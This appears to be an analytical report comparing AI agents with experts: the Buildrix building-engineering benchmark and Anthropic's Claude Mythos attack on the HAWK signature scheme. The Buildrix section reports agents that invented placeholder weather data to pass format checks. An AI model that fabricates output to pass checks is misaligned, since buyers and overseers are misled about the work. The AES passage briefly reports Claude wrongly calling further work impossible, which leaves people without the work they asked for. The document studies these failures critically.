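In *Buildrix*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026) made a much more careful comparison. They gave AI agents eight jobs that building engineers had already completed, such as predicting how many people will be in a building the next day. A run took nine minutes and cost $0.58 on average, while the engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours on each job. The agents averaged 78 points out of 100 and the engineers 84. On three of the eight jobs, the agents matched or beat the engineer.

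The paper names the six models and their harnesses, describes the scoring and reports the failures, so it answers most of the eight questions, though its answers about the people are the weakest.

Each task has one engineer, so the results can't show how much engineers differ. Five of the tasks are about operating and controlling buildings, and four of the benchmark's eight fields have no tasks. Seven tasks came from self-described builders of AI agents, who may have offered work they thought would suit an agent. Each task also had to come with all its data and a numerical scoring scheme, which rules out work such as visiting a site to find out why a room is cold or persuading an architect to move a duct.

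The engineers reported their own hours, and Jiang and colleagues don't break them down. In a real project, those hours could include learning the software, finding the data and working out what the client wanted. The agents started after this work was done. An AI reviewer had questioned each contributor until the request was complete, which took a median of 16 rounds and 65 minutes of the contributor's time. Adding those minutes to the agent's time would cut its speed advantage on an eight-hour job from about 53-fold to 6.5-fold.

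Those 65 minutes made a large difference. When Jiang and colleagues gave the agents the engineers' original requests, they succeeded 5 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when given the completed requests for the same tasks. The 5 percent figure probably understates how well the agents would do in ordinary use, though. In one task, nine runs retrieved the correct weather data but failed because the output lacked columns of coordinates, which the request hadn't asked for. A client would have asked for the missing columns and received them a minute later.

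Even if the engineers overstated their hours by a factor of four, the shortest job would still have taken two hours, longer than the request and the run together. The agents were faster, but we can't tell from the paper how many times faster.

The six-point gap in quality needs more careful interpretation. The engineers succeeded on 100 percent of the tasks because Jiang and colleagues accepted a task only if the engineer's own work passed. The agents succeeded in 79 percent of their runs. A fair human baseline would require other engineers to attempt the same tasks, and some would presumably fail.

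Agents did at least as well as the engineer on three tasks. On two of them, the engineer scored only 27 and 56. Those scores are low because the pass marks were close to the engineers' own results, so they don't necessarily indicate poor work. The third task, modelling a heat pump, is more convincing. The engineer scored 94.4, and 11 runs scored 99.5 or more because the agents noticed that the pump behaved differently in cold weather, which the engineer's method had missed.

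Because the agents matched or beat the engineers on these three tasks, the average gap of six points also understates how far behind they were on the other five. A six-point average over eight tasks is 48 points in total, so the gap on those five tasks must average at least 9.6 points.

Some of the agents' failures came from the test setup. The GPT models had no internet access for the weather task, and Jiang and colleagues say that the affected runs need repeating. But several agents made up results when tools were missing. In nine runs, agents filled the weather files with placeholder values, which passed the format checks and earned 50 points. An invented weather record would be worthless to a buyer, who might not notice that it was invented.

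All this changes the price comparison. Suppose an engineer charges $100 an hour for an eight-hour job, checking an agent's work takes an hour, and the engineer redoes the failures from scratch. Adding the cost of writing the request to the formula for cost per accepted result gives these totals:

| Costs included | Cost per job | Times cheaper than the engineer's $800 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's run | $0.58 | about 1,400 |
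| The run and writing the request | $109 | 7.3 |
| The run, the request and checking | $209 | 3.8 |
| The run, the request, checking and redoing 21 percent of jobs | $377 | 2.1 |

The engineer would need some instructions too. A company that used the same request for ten buildings could also spread the cost of writing it, which would bring the last figure to about $279. Running the agent again after a failure might be cheaper than redoing the job by hand. But if an engineer has to redo 21 percent of the jobs, the agent can be at most about 4.8 times cheaper, even if it costs nothing to run.

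A saving of half or more on an eight-hour job is still large. The pilot supports a claim that agents can do most well-specified jobs of this kind quickly and cheaply. The pilot is too small to rank the models. Each had only about 24 scored runs, so the difference between Claude Haiku 5.5's 88 percent success rate and Claude Opus 5.5's 78 percent is only two or three runs.

### Sixty hours against two years

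Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message). HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard that would withstand quantum computers. Working with one researcher, Mythos needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage charges.

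There is little doubt about the attack itself. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) records that HAWK's designers reviewed it and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process on 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green notes that such an attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys.

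The size of the improvement depends on the estimate used. Anthropic describes HAWK's key strength as effectively cut in half. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, the technical paper by Straznickas and Weis, lowers the estimated number of operations needed to break HAWK-512, one of the sizes proposed for real use, from 2^150 to at most 2^108. The new exponent is 72 percent of the original. Their less cautious estimate is about 2^81, whose exponent is close to half the original. They recovered keys only for HAWK-256, a smaller version that the designers had published as a challenge. Breaking HAWK-512 remains far beyond any computer.

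#### What the human comparison is

The two years are how long HAWK was under review. Nobody recorded how many experts studied it, for how many hours, or how many of them were looking for this kind of attack. The two years can't be converted into human working time, so dividing them by 60 hours gives a meaningless ratio.

May 2025 is a better starting point, because two specialists published most of the method then. HAWK's public key is a disguised description of a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), and the secret key removes the disguise. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that anyone who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice could reduce the problem of finding the secret key to one of at most half the size. They didn't have such a symmetry, but Mythos found a way to calculate one from the public key and then used their method to recover the secret key.

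In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Van Gent says that in hindsight only one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks came very close, and that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction.

This step stayed open for about a year, until Anthropic told HAWK's designers about it in June 2026, though it may look modest in hindsight. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reproduces a message from Cong Ling, whose team had proposed two other attacks on HAWK, saying that AI had outpaced them both times.

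Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) submitted their own attack, in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, on 30 July, two days after Anthropic's announcement. The computation these attacks need grows exponentially with the dimension of the lattice problem the attacker has to solve. For HAWK-512, the earlier analysis required solving problems in up to 513 dimensions. Mureau and Pellet-Mary reduced this to 385, and Mythos reduced it to 257. PostQuantum's *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) also describes a weaker attack, from a paper dated 17 July, that GPT-5.6 produced with little human guidance.

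The evidence that Mythos was faster is better than the evidence that it was cheaper. At $150 an hour, $100,000 pays for about 670 hours of a specialist's time, or four months of full-time work. Someone who knew van Gent and Pulles's work well might have found the missing symmetry in that time, or might never have found it.

#### How many other targets there were

Anthropic says it broadened its search after finding the HAWK attack and an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, which suggests these were among its first targets. It then found attacks on weakened versions of other ciphers, and small improvements to a few more attacks. But it doesn't say how many schemes Mythos tried without success, and it describes the HAWK and AES attacks as the strongest it had found. If four other attempts had each cost $100,000 and failed, the total for all six would be $600,000, or $300,000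 for each of the two main attacks.

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Anthropic helped to build, gives some idea of how often models fail. It tested five models on 142 schemes for which no practical attack was known. The models broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength, or 4 to 8 percent. These rates don't predict how often a $100,000 search would succeed, because the benchmark used modest budgets and counted only attacks fast enough to run. Mythos's attack on HAWK-512 would be a failure by that standard. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that spending $100,000 will also break the next scheme.

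#### What the researcher contributed

The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices. According to Anthropic, the researcher's advice was mostly about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking. Straznickas and Weis credit AI assistance for most of the mathematical discoveries and describe their own part as mainly "directing, organizing and verifying AI work". A week of the researcher's time at $150 an hour would add $6,000, so leaving it out hardly affects the total cost.

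Choosing the target may have been worth more than a week's pay. In May 2026, before Mythos attacked the assumption, NIST had publicly asked for more analysis of it, and van Gent and Pulles had already shown what to look for. A researcher who used the same model on a scheme without such leads might have spent $100,000 and found nothing.

Encouragement can matter as well. In the AES project, Claude first answered that no improvement was possible and later proposed switching to another cipher, and a researcher had to tell it to keep going. Checking the AES attack also cost much more than checking the HAWK attack, which a program could test. The full AES attack is too slow to run, so Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check it and writing the paper. At $150 an hour, 300 hours would add $45,000 to the roughly $100,000 spent on the model.

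### The HAWK claim rewritten

A reader could easily take Anthropic's account to mean that an AI did in 60 hours what experts had failed to do in two years. A version limited to the evidence is longer:

By June 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had found a faster attack on the HAWK signature scheme. Finding, developing and verifying it took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage charges. One researcher, who was not a lattice specialist, directed the work over a week. The attack supplies a step missing from a method that two specialists published in May 2025. It recovered keys for a reduced test version and lowered the estimated number of operations needed to break HAWK-512 from 2^150 to at most 2^108. Nobody has measured how long people spent looking for the same step, and Anthropic has not said how many other schemes its models failed to weaken.
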